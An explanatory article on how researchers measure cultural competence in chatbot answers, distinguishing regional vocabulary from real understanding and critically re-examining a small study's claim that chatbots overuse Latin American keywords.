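# Regional keywords and cultural understanding in chatbot answers: how to tell surface vocabulary from substantive competence

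## What is the difference between using a culture's words and understanding the culture?

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. People in many countries use them for letters, stories, advice and ideas, and a good answer often depends on local custom. Researchers have built tests of cultural competence, meaning how well a model's answers fit the knowledge, manners and expectations of a particular community. Some of these tests look mainly at regional terms, which are words or names tied to a place or community, such as a dish, a festival, a personal name, a town or a piece of slang. Regional terms are easy to see and count, but it is much less clear what they show about a model's grasp of the culture.

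A chatbot can use the correct word from a culture and still get its associations wrong. *JuICE* (2026), a collection of mistakes by three 2025 models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B), includes two examples involving jasmine, or *melati* in Indonesian. In one, a story set in Indonesia lists the scent among the pleasant smells of the city, although it reminds Indonesian readers of funerals and ceremonies. In the other, apparently set in Java, the smell is a sign of peace. The explanation attached to that mistake says that people in Java use jasmine when they wash a body and scatter flowers for the dead, and that a sudden smell of it suggests a spirit is near. The passage therefore reads like the start of a ghost story when it is meant to be calm.

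### Where the distinction comes from

The best-known account of this difference comes from anthropology. In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, Geertz (1973) borrowed an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in which two boys each contract the right eyelid. One has a twitch, and the other is deliberately winking to send a friend a message in a code they both know. A third boy may parody the wink to amuse his friends, and may practise the parody at home before a mirror. A camera would record the same movement in every case. A thin description covers only that movement, while a thick description explains what the boy is doing, such as winking, mocking or rehearsing. Geertz considered thick description the ethnographer's real work, and judged an account by whether it could tell winks from twitches and real winks from mimicked ones. The statement that jasmine smells sweet is true, but it is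 a thin description.

Geertz also held that "culture is public because meaning is". A wink gets its meaning from a code that members of the group recognise, and an observer can study that code without looking inside anyone's head. In the same essay, Geertz warned against turning culture into traits and counting them, which he saw as a way to avoid interpreting it.

Geert Hofstede, who compared national cultures using questionnaires completed by IBM employees, pictured culture as an onion. His account in BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* puts symbols, such as words, gestures, dress and flags, in the outer layer. Under them are heroes, the people a culture treats as models, then rituals such as greetings and ceremonies. At the core are values, which children absorb early and adults can seldom discuss. Symbols are outermost because groups easily invent them, drop them and copy them from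 one another. This gives a reason, which Geertz does not supply, for discounting vocabulary as evidence of cultural understanding, since anyone can learn a word like *melati* from a phrasebook.

The onion model doesn't show how much a mistake at each layer upsets people. In *Culturally Responsive Teaching and the Brain*, a book for schoolteachers, Hammond (2015) distinguishes three levels of culture. Surface culture is food, dress, music and holidays. Shallow culture is the unspoken rules about courtesy, eye contact, personal space and time. Deep culture is the tacit assumptions about good and bad, health and how a group holds together. People react more strongly at each deeper level. A change in surface culture upsets few people, breaking an unspoken rule can cause mistrust or offence, and challenging a deep assumption can produce culture shock. If this is roughly right, a list of foods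 and festivals covers the level where mistakes upset people least.

All of these schemes simplify. Hofstede describes whole nations, and warns against applying a national average to an individual. Hammond sorts topics into levels, but jasmine fits more than one, since a flower is as concrete as a dish or a dress, yet its smell can carry the emotional charge that she reserves for deep culture. Hofstede's own definition suggests why. A symbol has a meaning that only members of the culture recognise, so even the outermost layer of culture has some depth. Geertz offers no rule for deciding when a description is thick enough, and called cultural analysis intrinsically incomplete. It seems best, then, to judge depth by what someone can do with an item. By that test, a question about food can be deep, such as what to serve mourners, and a question about values can be shallow if a memorised survey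 percentage will answer it.

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) applied Ryle's and Geertz's terms to the testing of AI in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. In their workshops, 37 people in Pakistan, Sri Lanka and India judged AI-generated pictures of their own cultures, and accuracy was only one of many grounds for their judgments. The researchers concluded that thin measures alone cannot capture cultural representation, though they grant that thin description is useful, for instance as a factual baseline.

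*JuICE* adapts this framework to mistakes in text. A thin error is one that a reader can check directly, such as faulty grammar or a wrong fact. For example, one response credits an Indonesian university with a bachelor's programme in environmental science that it does not offer. Recognising a thick error takes cultural interpretation. Some thick errors get a connotation wrong, as in the jasmine stories. Others concern fit, as when a response adds making traditional snacks to the activities of an educational garden where everything else is farming, or specificity, as when a phrase equates religious activities with Islamic recitation in a country that officially recognises six religions. Problems with tone and missing context also count as thick. The border between thin and thick is not sharp. *JuICE* counts as thick a list of Indonesia's minority religions that omits Catholicism and Confucianism.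 Anyone can check that list against the official six, but it takes interpretation to judge that the answer needed to include them all.

### What counts as substantive competence

Substantive competence means getting a culture's facts, norms, connotations and context right, and using them in an answer or action. Observers can look for four behaviours. The model states the facts correctly, for instance that jasmine has a part in Javanese funerals. It explains why the custom matters, which for jasmine means what the smell signals and to whom. It applies the knowledge unprompted, for instance by choosing a different scent for a scene of a cheerful evening in Jakarta. It also leaves the custom out when it does not apply, for instance by not mentioning spirits in a recipe for jasmine tea.

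Understanding a culture includes recognising when it is relevant to the task. In *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*, Pawar, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 300 papers and described cultural awareness as three steps. A model has to recognise the social context, decide whether culture matters for the task, and then interpret the elements of the task accordingly. Culture matters for detecting hate speech, because norms differ, but not for mathematical reasoning. A model that brings local custom into every answer would fail at the second step, even if it described the custom accurately.

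The four behaviours are worth keeping apart because models can manage one without another. GPT-4 wrote a story that presented *khakhra*, a ready-to-eat snack from Gujarat, as a freshly cooked breakfast. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that case along with a larger test of six models, in which 88% of stories set in India misrepresented the culture somewhere. But when the researchers turned the mistakes into plain questions, models answered 76.9% of them correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages, so the models had much of the knowledge that their stories seemed to lack.

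Units of measurement allow a cleaner test, because each country has a fixed right answer. For *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations in which the user hints at their country, for example by mentioning the French shop Fnac, and then asks for the temperature in a picture. They tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and models from the Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.2 families. When asked outright where the user came from, the best model in each family was right about 80% of the time after one hint and almost always after two. The same models chose the user's own unit far less reliably. Telling the larger models to work out the country before answering closed most of the gap, so they could identify the country and knew its unit, but did not reliably connect the two without being told to.

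Applying cultural knowledge sometimes involves no regional terms. *Culture is Everywhere*, by Oh, Cha and colleagues, gives the example of an email to a superior in a Korean workplace, which typically opens with a remark about the weather and good wishes. A user who asks for such an email has not asked about culture, and a fully competent reply might contain no words from a list of Korean terms.

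The four-part definition is closer to the anthropologist Ward Goodenough's view of culture, which Geertz attacked, than to Geertz's own. Goodenough held that a culture consists of whatever people must know or believe to behave acceptably in the eyes of its members. Geertz objected that this locates culture in people's heads and reduces its description to a book of rules. Goodenough's view may well fail as a theory of what culture is, but acceptability to members is about the best standard for a newcomer, or for a chatbot, that an outside observer can check.

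We can make this measurement without settling whether a language model "really" understands anything in the sense that philosophers dispute. People who disagree about machine understanding can agree that the jasmine story doesn't work for Indonesian readers, and can make the same prediction about the next story. Researchers study human cultures in much the same way. Hofstede calls culture a construct, meaning that researchers can't observe it directly and instead infer it from what people say and do. The inference is useful if it predicts what else those people will say and do.

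A model might still pass by reciting explanations from its training text. Evaluators can test for this with situations that the training text is unlikely to contain. They can also look inside the model while leaving the philosophy aside. *The Culture Within* (2026), which studies how models process cultural information internally, starts from the point that a model may encode a norm without relying on it. Experiments can also test whether a model relies on the norms it encodes.

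### The measuring tools

A benchmark is a task and a scoring rule used together as a proxy for an ability that nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used this definition in a review of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. In one of them, the task is to solve school word problems, an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the right number, and the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning. A cultural score is any number meant to measure how well a text or model fits or understands a culture, whether or not it comes from a full benchmark.

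Tasks differ first in whether the model chooses from given options (multiple-choice) or answers in free text (open-ended). This can change the result greatly. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 97.2% on 59 multiple-choice questions about the Igbo culture of southeastern Nigeria, but gave fully correct explanations for the same questions only 26.0% of the time. Oh and colleagues criticize a "trivia-centered paradigm" in which multiple-choice and short-answer questions reduce culture to isolated facts.

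Free text is harder to score. The easiest method is word-list matching, in which a researcher lists culture-specific items (objects, customs or names that belong to one culture) and a program counts how many of them appear in the answer. Semantic similarity is a little more flexible. A program turns the answer and a reference text into two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, chosen so that texts on related subjects get similar lists. It then computes the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), and a value near 1 means that the texts are close. But texts can be close in subject and still disagree, so a passage that calls jasmine peaceful could score as quite similar to one that calls it eerie.

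An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's output, usually against written instructions. It can in principle read a whole answer and judge its meaning, but *JuICE* found that AI judges often miss thick errors. A native rater is a person from the community concerned who grades or marks up the output. Native raters are best placed to judge connotation, but they are expensive, and they disagree because members of a culture differ among themselves. Raters from different countries also use scales differently. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters kept to the middle of a satisfaction scale while Americans readily gave high scores, so the same average can mean different things in two countries.

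Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks for every kind of ability. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score, while only 17.1% used AI judges and 13.0% used human ratings.

### How a score can track vocabulary instead

Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about the thing it is named for. A bathroom scale has excellent validity as a measure of weight but very little as a measure of health, although the two are somewhat related. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmarks they studied came with evidence of construct validity. They advise designers to measure the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon", which means controlling for other abilities that could affect the score.

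Suppose a cultural score counts words from a list of Indonesian items that includes *melati* (jasmine), *pendopo* (a Javanese pavilion) and *klepon* (a traditional snack). In one invented story, a grandfather sits in the *pendopo*, eats *klepon* and enjoys the peaceful scent of *melati*. In another, a family smells flowers in an empty house at night, and the grandmother tells the children to be quiet. The first story scores three points and the second none, though an Indonesian reader might well prefer the second. The count misses what jasmine means in the culture, including its association with ghosts, and it rewards packing in local words. The second fault is the bigger problem because a model's score can rise without any change in its competence.

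A count of regional terms may be a tolerable clue to which human writers have lived in a place, because people who know a place well often know its words. The count is less reliable for a language model, which can produce the vocabulary whenever a prompt names a country, whether or not it knows the place well.

Better tools reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. An AI judge or a hurried native rater could repeat the word list's error by treating local colour as a sign of authenticity. Whether they do so in practice needs to be tested case by case.

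### When the local word is part of the competence

An answer sometimes needs regional terms, and they are not suspect in themselves. Alongside the jasmine example, *JuICE* opens with a story set in Bangladesh whose mistake is its generic setting. The character is in a coffee shop, where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall, a *tong er dokan*. One of the benchmark's thick categories covers answers so hollow or generic that they fail to address the culture in question. In the experiment on units, Miao and colleagues tested only for the right word. A traveller who asks what to order for breakfast needs the name on the menu, and "a steamed rice cake" is close to useless without it.

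*Cultural Authenticity* (2026) goes further and argues that people express cultural identity primarily through tangible things, though it too warns of "touristic" markers. Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, accept that changing only the names and objects in a text may be appropriate when the aim is to keep the content and make it more familiar to a new audience.

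The complaint, then, has to be about lexical stuffing, which means adding regional terms that do not improve an answer, whether or not anyone intends it. Keyword overuse is different and easier to count. It means using regional terms more often than local people do when they answer the same question, so a researcher must compare the chatbot's answers with local people's to establish it. A chatbot could overuse keywords even if every one of them helped the reader, while a single useless regional term is enough to count as stuffing.

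## What did the study that reported keyword overuse measure?

The claim that chatbots overuse regional terms comes from a small study of Latin America, *Advancing Equitable AI* (Mora-Reyes, Drewyor and Reyes-Angulo, 2025), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. The researchers put the same questions to six language models and to local people, then counted the Latin American keywords in the answers. The models used more of them than the people did, which the researchers took to suggest "superficial keyword overuse rather than deep cultural understanding". The same paper introduces a cultural score that gives a model more points for using more keywords.

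### The questions, the people and the models

The researchers took their questions from Reddit. They searched 13 forums, such as r/AskLatinAmerica and r/Peru, for posts whose titles began with a question word in English, Spanish or Portuguese. They found 535 questions and picked 54 on identity, politics, society and history. Some are serious, such as how corruption affects Latin American societies. Others are more playful, such as what Guatemala could do to become "Guatebuena", a pun on *mala* and *buena*, the Spanish for bad and good.

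Twelve people living in Latin America, nine men and three women aged 18 to 35, wrote the human answers used for comparison. They came from countries including Ecuador, Argentina and Venezuela, and each answered a random share of the questions. The researchers merged their answers into two sets, V1 and V2, by choosing the most representative response to each question. They judged representativeness partly by semantic similarity, which may have lowered the human keyword counts, because an answer full of particular names and places is less likely to resemble the others.

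The models were ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and Grok, both as of April 2025, and four small open models: Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B, BLOOM-7B and Llama-2-7B. None of these models is current. The open models date from 2023 or earlier, and OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

The models received the questions in different ways, which matters for the study's most striking number. A program gave the open models one question at a time and let them write up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). ChatGPT and Grok each received a single instruction to read all the questions from one file and write the responses to another.

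### The keyword counts

The paper reports a "normalized" keyword frequency for each set of answers, but it doesn't define the normalization or list the keywords. A caption describes the frequency as per response, which is the most likely reading because a frequency per word would mean about 38 keywords in every Llama-2 answer. The table gives the published frequencies and answer lengths, and its last column is calculated from them. The paper's text gives no frequency for Zephyr.

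| Answers from | Keywords per answer | Average length (words) | Keywords per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.292 | 20.08 | 14.54 |
| Grok | 0.125 | 21.70 | 5.76 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.119 | 318.00 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.111 | 164.19 | 0.68 |
| BLOOM-7B | 0.086 | 475.53 | 0.18 |
| People, set V1 | 0.062 | 26.91 | 2.30 |
| People, set V2 | 0.021 | 45.33 | 0.46 |

All five models used more keywords per answer than either set of people. Per word, however, only ChatGPT and Grok used more than both sets. Mistral fell between the two, and Llama-2 and BLOOM used fewer than both. These three models used more keywords per answer only because they wrote much more. BLOOM wrote nearly 18 times as much as the people in V1.

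These rates are based on very few keywords. If the published figure is a plain average per answer, ChatGPT used about 16 keywords across 54 answers and Grok about 7, while the people used about 3 in one set (V1) and 1 in the other (V2). One more place name would have doubled the rate for V2. The two human sets differ by a factor of three, which is a larger ratio than the one between Grok and V1. The researchers ran significance tests on the tone of the answers but report none for the keyword counts, and Grok's lead of about four words over V1 could easily be chance. ChatGPT's lead is too large to dismiss as chance, but there is another problem with it.

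### ChatGPT's 81 words

The researchers also measured how varied the wording was, using the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. ChatGPT's ratio was 0.075. Grok's answers were about as long as ChatGPT's, but their ratio was 0.452. The two human sets had ratios of 0.445 and 0.371.

Type-token ratios fall as texts get longer, because common words repeat. The manual for WordSmith Tools, a program for analysing texts, gives about 40% as a plausible ratio for a 1,000-word article and about 2% for four million words. ChatGPT's 54 answers came to about 1,084 words in total, so a ratio near 40% would be unremarkable. A ratio of 7.5% means they contained only about 81 different words. By the same calculation, Grok's answers contained about 530 and the people's answers in V1 about 650.

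This assumes that the researchers pooled the answers before computing the ratio, which is the only sensible reading. If they had computed a ratio for each answer and averaged the results, a typical 20-word answer from ChatGPT would have consisted of one or two words repeated over and over.

ChatGPT most likely wrote nearly the same sentence each time, perhaps with a word or two changed, since it is hard to answer 54 different questions about Latin America with 81 words. This is an inference from two published averages, but other results in the paper fit it. When the researchers plotted the answers by meaning, ChatGPT's formed a tight cluster and the people's were more scattered, though this is weak evidence alone because Llama-2's also clustered. ChatGPT's median sentiment was 0.998 on a scale from −1 to 1, a score that repeating one cheerful sentence would produce.

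The instruction to fill a whole file may have caused the keyword overuse. Larionov and Eger (2025), in *BatchGEMBA*, had GPT-4o grade translations one at a time or several to a prompt. The correlation between its grades and human ones was 0.613 with one translation per prompt and 0.340 with two. With 16, its grading kept only 2% of its original quality. Grading translations is a different task from answering questions, so this shows only that GPT-4o's performance could drop sharply when it handled many items at once.

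ChatGPT may also have used a few lines of code to put a stock sentence in every row of the spreadsheet. According to OpenAI's help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, the chatbot writes and runs Python code for some tasks involving uploaded files. But the researchers say they sent their instruction through an API, the interface for programmers, which may not have offered the same tools. Either way, the instruction can't be the whole explanation, since Grok received the same one and gave varied answers.

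If ChatGPT did repeat a template, its keyword count means very little. A template that contained one listed keyword, perhaps the name of the region, would add to the count every time it appeared. Sixteen keywords could then reflect one choice of wording, and the figure of 0.292 would describe a failed attempt to fill in a spreadsheet rather than how ChatGPT replied when someone asked it about Peru. The paper names a public GitHub repository for its code and data. Reading the 54 answers beside the keyword list would show in a few minutes whether ChatGPT repeated a template.

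### The Cultural Expressiveness score

The paper's cultural score, called Cultural Expressiveness or CE, combines keyword use with two comparisons between the model's answers and the people's:

CE = 0.3 × *K* + 0.3 × (1 − Δ*S*) + 0.4 × *Sim*

*K* is the normalized keyword frequency. Δ*S* is the absolute difference between the sentiment of the model's answers and the average sentiment of the people's answers. A program based on DistilBERT, a small language model, scores the sentiment. *Sim* is the average cosine similarity between the model's answers and the two sets of human answers.

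The tone and similarity parts of the score rise as a model gets closer to what people wrote. The keyword part has no human target, so it rises with every extra keyword. A model that moved from the rate in V2 (0.021) to ChatGPT's rate (0.292) would gain 0.3 × 0.271, or about 0.08 points, for doing what Mora-Reyes and colleagues call superficial. Zephyr and Grok lead with published scores of 0.62 and 0.58, but the other four models score between 0.45 and 0.49, so an extra 0.08 points would move the lowest of those four above the other three.

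If the researchers had treated keywords the way their formula already treated tone, by subtracting the distance from the human rate, overuse would have lowered a model's score.

They chose the weights by trying different combinations and keeping the one whose scores correlated best with human ratings of cultural relevance. This gives the formula some empirical support, but not much, because the ratings covered only ten questions. The permitted weights ran from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, which allows 18 combinations that add up to 1. None of them gives keywords a weight of zero, so the search could not show whether the score would have worked better without them. (How other scores come to depend on word counts is the subject of a later section.)

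Regional terms could also affect the score through the sentiment part. The paper doesn't specify which DistilBERT program it used, but a popular one gives very different ratings depending on the country or cuisine named. Its description page, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, gives the example of a sentence saying only that a film was shot in a certain country. The program puts the probability that the sentence is positive at 0.89 for France and 0.08 for Afghanistan. Contributors to Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023) tried the same program on types of food. It rated Indian food as mostly positive, and Polish, Cantonese and Tunisian food as almost entirely negative. If the researchers used this program, the name of a dish could change a model's CE score twice, once as a keyword and once by wrongly shifting the sentiment rating.

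Matching the tone of people's answers also didn't necessarily make an answer good. People's answers were mostly negative, as one might expect given questions about corruption and colonization. BLOOM's answers were the closest to them in sentiment, with a median difference of only 0.022, but in one answer BLOOM wrote twice that it was happy to see the USA on the list of Latin American countries.

### Putting the published numbers through the formula

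The paper publishes all three components for Mistral, both before and after fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples. This makes it possible to check the scores. With the two similarity figures averaged, the formula gives:

Before: 0.3 × 0.111 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.979) + 0.4 × 0.356 = 0.18

After: 0.3 × 0.151 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.412) + 0.4 × 0.4145 = 0.39

The published scores, 0.49 and 0.70, are both about 0.31 higher than the formula allows, so correcting them leaves the gain at about 0.21 points but changes the percentage. The paper's main result is that fine-tuning improved cultural expressiveness by 42.9%, but a rise from 0.18 to 0.39 is an improvement of more than 110%. Neither percentage is very informative, because the starting score is in doubt.

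Adding 0.31 to every result doesn't reproduce the other models' published scores. For those models, the paper gives the median difference in sentiment. Mistral's median is the same 0.979 that appears among its published components. With the medians, the formula gives BLOOM about 0.41, close to its published 0.45, but it gives ChatGPT about −0.04, compared with a published 0.48. The term 1 − Δ*S* can fall below zero because sentiment runs from −1 to 1, so two answers can differ by as much as 2. Halving the difference would prevent this, but it gives Mistral 0.33 before fine-tuning and 0.45 after, which still don't match its published scores.

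Either the researchers rescaled the components in a way the paper doesn't describe, or there is a mistake in the formula, the components or the scores. Which it is affects how much keyword overuse raises a model's score. If they rescaled the keyword frequencies so that the highest, ChatGPT's, counted as 1, the increase from 0.021 to 0.292 would add about 0.28 points instead of 0.08, which is nearly half the score of the best untuned model.

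### The fine-tuned model

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral on the 54 questions and the people's answers to them. Its keyword frequency rose from 0.111 to 0.151, which the researchers list as a 36% improvement, "indicating enhanced use of culturally relevant terms". But the people had used keywords at rates of 0.062 and 0.021. Mistral already exceeded both rates before fine-tuning, so the increase moved it further from the people's answers. By the standard the researchers applied to the untuned models, this is a worse result.

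The extra keywords contributed little to the overall gain, however. Of the 0.21 points that the formula gives, about 0.17 came from Mistral's answers becoming less cheerful, 0.02 from greater similarity to the people's answers and 0.01 from keywords. The change in tone may well be an improvement for questions about corruption, but a model can learn to sound critical without learning anything about Ecuador.

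It is also unclear which questions the researchers used for this test. The paper describes putting 50 new questions to Mistral before and after fine-tuning. But the "before" figures for keywords, sentiment and similarity all match those for the earlier 54 questions to three decimal places, which would almost never happen with different questions. The paper also describes no human answers to the 50 new questions, which would be needed to compute the similarity and the difference in sentiment.

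The researchers may have reused the old "before" figures and tested only the fine-tuned model on new questions, so the two columns would compare answers to different questions. Or both columns may come from the original 54 questions, which would mean the model was tested largely on its own training material. Either way, the gain is poor evidence that the model would do better on unseen questions.

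The sample answers are more convincing evidence of progress. Asked about Paraguay, the original Mistral placed Uruguay on the country's western border. The fine-tuned version lists the neighbours correctly, with Bolivia to the northwest. Fixing this simple factual error is useful, though a keyword count probably wouldn't reflect it. But the new answer also includes the phrase "correcting earlier geographic confusion", which is strange because the question was fresh and the model had no earlier answer to correct. The paper doesn't explain the phrase.

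### From overuse to superficiality

The researchers conclude that the models used more keywords than people did and, going beyond the counts, that this use was superficial. As evidence of superficiality, they cite ChatGPT, whose answers were less similar to the people's (0.292 and 0.334 for the two sets) than Zephyr's were (0.374 and 0.413). But repeated stock sentences would score low on similarity with or without keywords. Grok's similarity scores were close to ChatGPT's, at 0.312 and 0.305, and Grok had the second-highest CE score.

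The mistakes the paper cites to show a lack of cultural understanding don't help much either. They come from BLOOM and Mistral, which used far fewer keywords than ChatGPT. Mistral credits Suriname with producing the Indian cricketer Sachin Tendulkar in one example and invents Spanish and Portuguese names for popcorn in another. These are thin errors, unlike the misuse of jasmine in the Indonesian stories.

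The study measured keyword overuse by counting keywords, and nobody judged whether a keyword improved the answer that contained it. The counts would be the same whether a person in Quito found Grok's regional terms helpful, irrelevant or patronising. The study therefore provides no direct evidence of lexical stuffing.

The study's evidence of overuse is thin too. It shows that in April 2025, five models used more words per answer from an unpublished list than twelve people did. For three of the models, the difference disappears or becomes ambiguous after adjusting for length, and ChatGPT's figure probably reflects repeated sentences. The remaining evidence is Grok's result, which involves about seven words. It remains plausible that chatbots rely on regional terms because they lack a deeper grasp of a culture, but this study only suggests it.

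The comparison with local people is still the right way to look for overuse, and researchers could repeat it with more respondents, a published list and one question per prompt. They would also need to vary the task, because the tendency can reverse. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) found that five models removed many of the writers' own cultural markers when processing texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English.

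## Why might chatbots name local things more often than local people do?

The counts from Latin America are too small to establish that chatbots overuse regional terms, but there are reasons to expect it, and several could be true at once. Some have to do with people, who leave out much of what they know. Others have to do with how models write about cultures and how training shapes that writing.

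### What neighbours leave unsaid

Common ground is the knowledge that two speakers share and can each count on the other having. The philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity explains why it shortens what they say. Speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, but the maxim continues, "do not make your contribution more informative than is required" (quoted in Clark and Bangerter, 2004, *Changing ideas about reference*). How much is enough depends on the listener. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, give the example of someone who points at an empty chair and says "That woman is named Veronica", which works only if the listener knows who has just been sitting there. They call fitting words to particular listeners audience design.

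Common ground can greatly shorten speech. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes two partners who had to identify the same figures repeatedly. They needed 54 words to settle on a figure in the first round, 11 in the third and four in the sixth.

Suppose that in late October a neighbour asks a woman in Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, about her weekend plans. She might say, "Going to see my mother. The flowers are already in the car." The neighbour knows that her mother is dead and that families visit graves at this time of year. If a foreign colleague asked, she might say, "It's Día de Muertos, when we visit our dead. I'm taking *cempasúchil*, which are marigolds, and *pan de muerto*, a sweet bread, to my mother's grave." She describes the same plans to both, but uses three regional terms with the colleague and none with the neighbour.

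A chatbot often can't tell whether a local or an outsider is asking, and the longer answer is safer because both would understand it. People answering a written question can also rely on what the question already says. Clark and Bangerter distinguish new information from given information, which the speaker believes the listener already has. A question that names Guatemala makes Guatemala given information, so a person has little reason to repeat the name. If a keyword list includes country names, leaving them out would be enough to lower people's counts.

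But common ground can also make people use more names. Sacks and Schegloff, in *Two Preferences in the Organization of Reference to Persons in Conversation*, found that speakers prefer to refer to people in a way the listener will recognise, such as by name. The woman in Oaxaca might equally tell her neighbour, "We'll be at Xoxo from ten, and Chuy's bringing the mezcal." That sentence has a town's nickname, a man's nickname and a local drink, all unexplained. Common ground reliably removes explanations, but its effect on how many regional terms people use depends on the subject and on which terms the researcher counts. A list of famous festivals and dishes would miss "Xoxo" and "Chuy". None of these researchers studied chatbots or counted regional terms, so their work makes low human counts plausible but doesn't show that common ground caused them.

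### Marking some cultures as different

Linguists call a category unmarked when speakers treat it as the default and marked when they single it out, as in "nurse" and "male nurse". *CULTURE-GEN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) looked for this pattern in three older models, GPT-4, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The models completed sentences about a neighbour from one of 110 countries and regions, such as an Algerian neighbour who "probably likes to eat" something for dinner. Each model wrote 100 completions per country on each of eight topics, including food, music and clothing.

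Li and colleagues counted how often completions contained the word "traditional" or the culture's name, and how often they contained parentheses, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)". Nearly all of GPT-4's completions about clothing in African, Central Asian and South Asian countries contained "traditional" or the culture's name. Parentheses were most common for Central Asia, Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia. When the prompt gave no nationality, both markers almost disappeared, appearing in at most 10 in 100 completions and usually three or fewer. The researchers conclude that the models treat some cultures as the in-group and explain the rest to it.

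But marking a culture is different from using its vocabulary. Their example of a marked answer is "traditional Algerian cuisine", which names no dish. Their unmarked example, "couscous and Merguez sausages", has two regional terms. A model could therefore mark a culture heavily and still score low on a keyword count. Latin American countries were also among the least marked in Mistral's completions, so these results don't explain why a model would overuse Latin American keywords.

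Later work found that models often write about Latin American countries from an outsider's point of view. *InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) had five models write interview scripts in which a reporter talks to local people in ten countries. An AI judge decided whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider. With GPT-4o (the May 2024 version), the reporter sounded like an outsider in 6.5% of scripts set in the United States, 57% of those set in Mexico and 70% of those set in Cuba. The four smaller models, from Meta, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, showed the same gap. "Traditional" was among the top topic words for most of the other countries but not for the United States.

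Wan and colleagues also tested whether a lack of knowledge caused the gap. In a preliminary experiment, giving ChatGPT relevant passages from Wikipedia or Reddit did not shrink it. Instructions about fairness did, but mainly by making the reporter an outsider everywhere. With the most elaborate instructions, ChatGPT's reporter sounded like an outsider in 80% of the American scripts and at least 88% of the others. So instructions can change the reporter's stance, but more knowledge alone may not.

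The newest evidence comes from image generators, some of which use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before drawing the image. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, 2026) collected rewrites from DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. They used 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", first in English with no country and then for 31 combinations of place and language. Their markedness score is one minus the cosine similarity between the rewrite with no country and the rewrite for a given combination, so a higher score means that naming the place changed the text more.

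The United States had the lowest score in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom. Finland, prompted in Finnish, scored up to 0.47. Language may explain some of this difference, because the researchers compared every rewrite with an English one. But Germany, prompted in German, scored lower than Australia and India did in English, so language can't explain all of it.

The rewrites also contained stock vocabulary. The most distinctive words for Mexico included "sombrero", "mariachi", "cactus" and "tacos". Urman and colleagues measured how widely such words spread across unrelated subjects and found the widest spread in Swiss and Nordic settings. At least one of a setting's ten most distinctive words appeared in 77% to 96% of its prompts, and prompts for Finland included snow and birch trees even when the subject was politics or advertising. This is closer to lexical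 stuffing than anything in the Latin American study, since a word added regardless of subject is unlikely to improve every text. The Swiss and Nordic results also suggest that the default is the United States, or perhaps the English-speaking world, rather than the West as a whole. The main limitation is that a rewriter has to supply things an image can show, so it may add more local objects than a chatbot answering a question would.

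### The visitor's view and the case for visible features

A third possibility is that models describe a culture as a visitor would. *Cultural Authenticity* tests this by comparing what models mention when they describe a country with what people there consider important in their own culture. It uses answers from an existing survey in which people in Italy, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, Mexico, Brazil and India said in their own words which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" mattered most to them.

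Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the things they mentioned into 11 categories, such as architecture, cuisine, customs and values, plus a category for anything else. The researchers checked 258 of the labelled answers and found the labels 97% accurate. Each country's "importance vector" lists each category's share of that country's labels. On average across the nine countries, buildings and physical spaces made up 45% of the labels, customs 14%, cuisine 7%, and values, norms and beliefs 7%.

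For the models, the researchers wrote 85 prompts, most of them general requests to describe a country or its culture. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each prompt five times for each country, giving 425 answers per model and country. Gemini 2.5 Pro then recorded which categories each answer mentioned at all. If *c*ₖ is the number of answers that mention category *k*, that category's entry in the model's vector is

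*c*ₖ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₁).

The researchers found that the models spread their mentions much more evenly than people did. GPT-4o matched people best in France, Italy and Mexico, and Gemini matched them best in the other six countries. GPT-4o and Claude matched people less well in countries culturally further from the United States, while Gemini showed no clear trend. The three models' errors were almost the same, with correlations of about 0.97. The researchers compare the pattern to the "tourist gaze", sociologist John Urry's term for the way tourists focus on whatever is striking and easy to consume.

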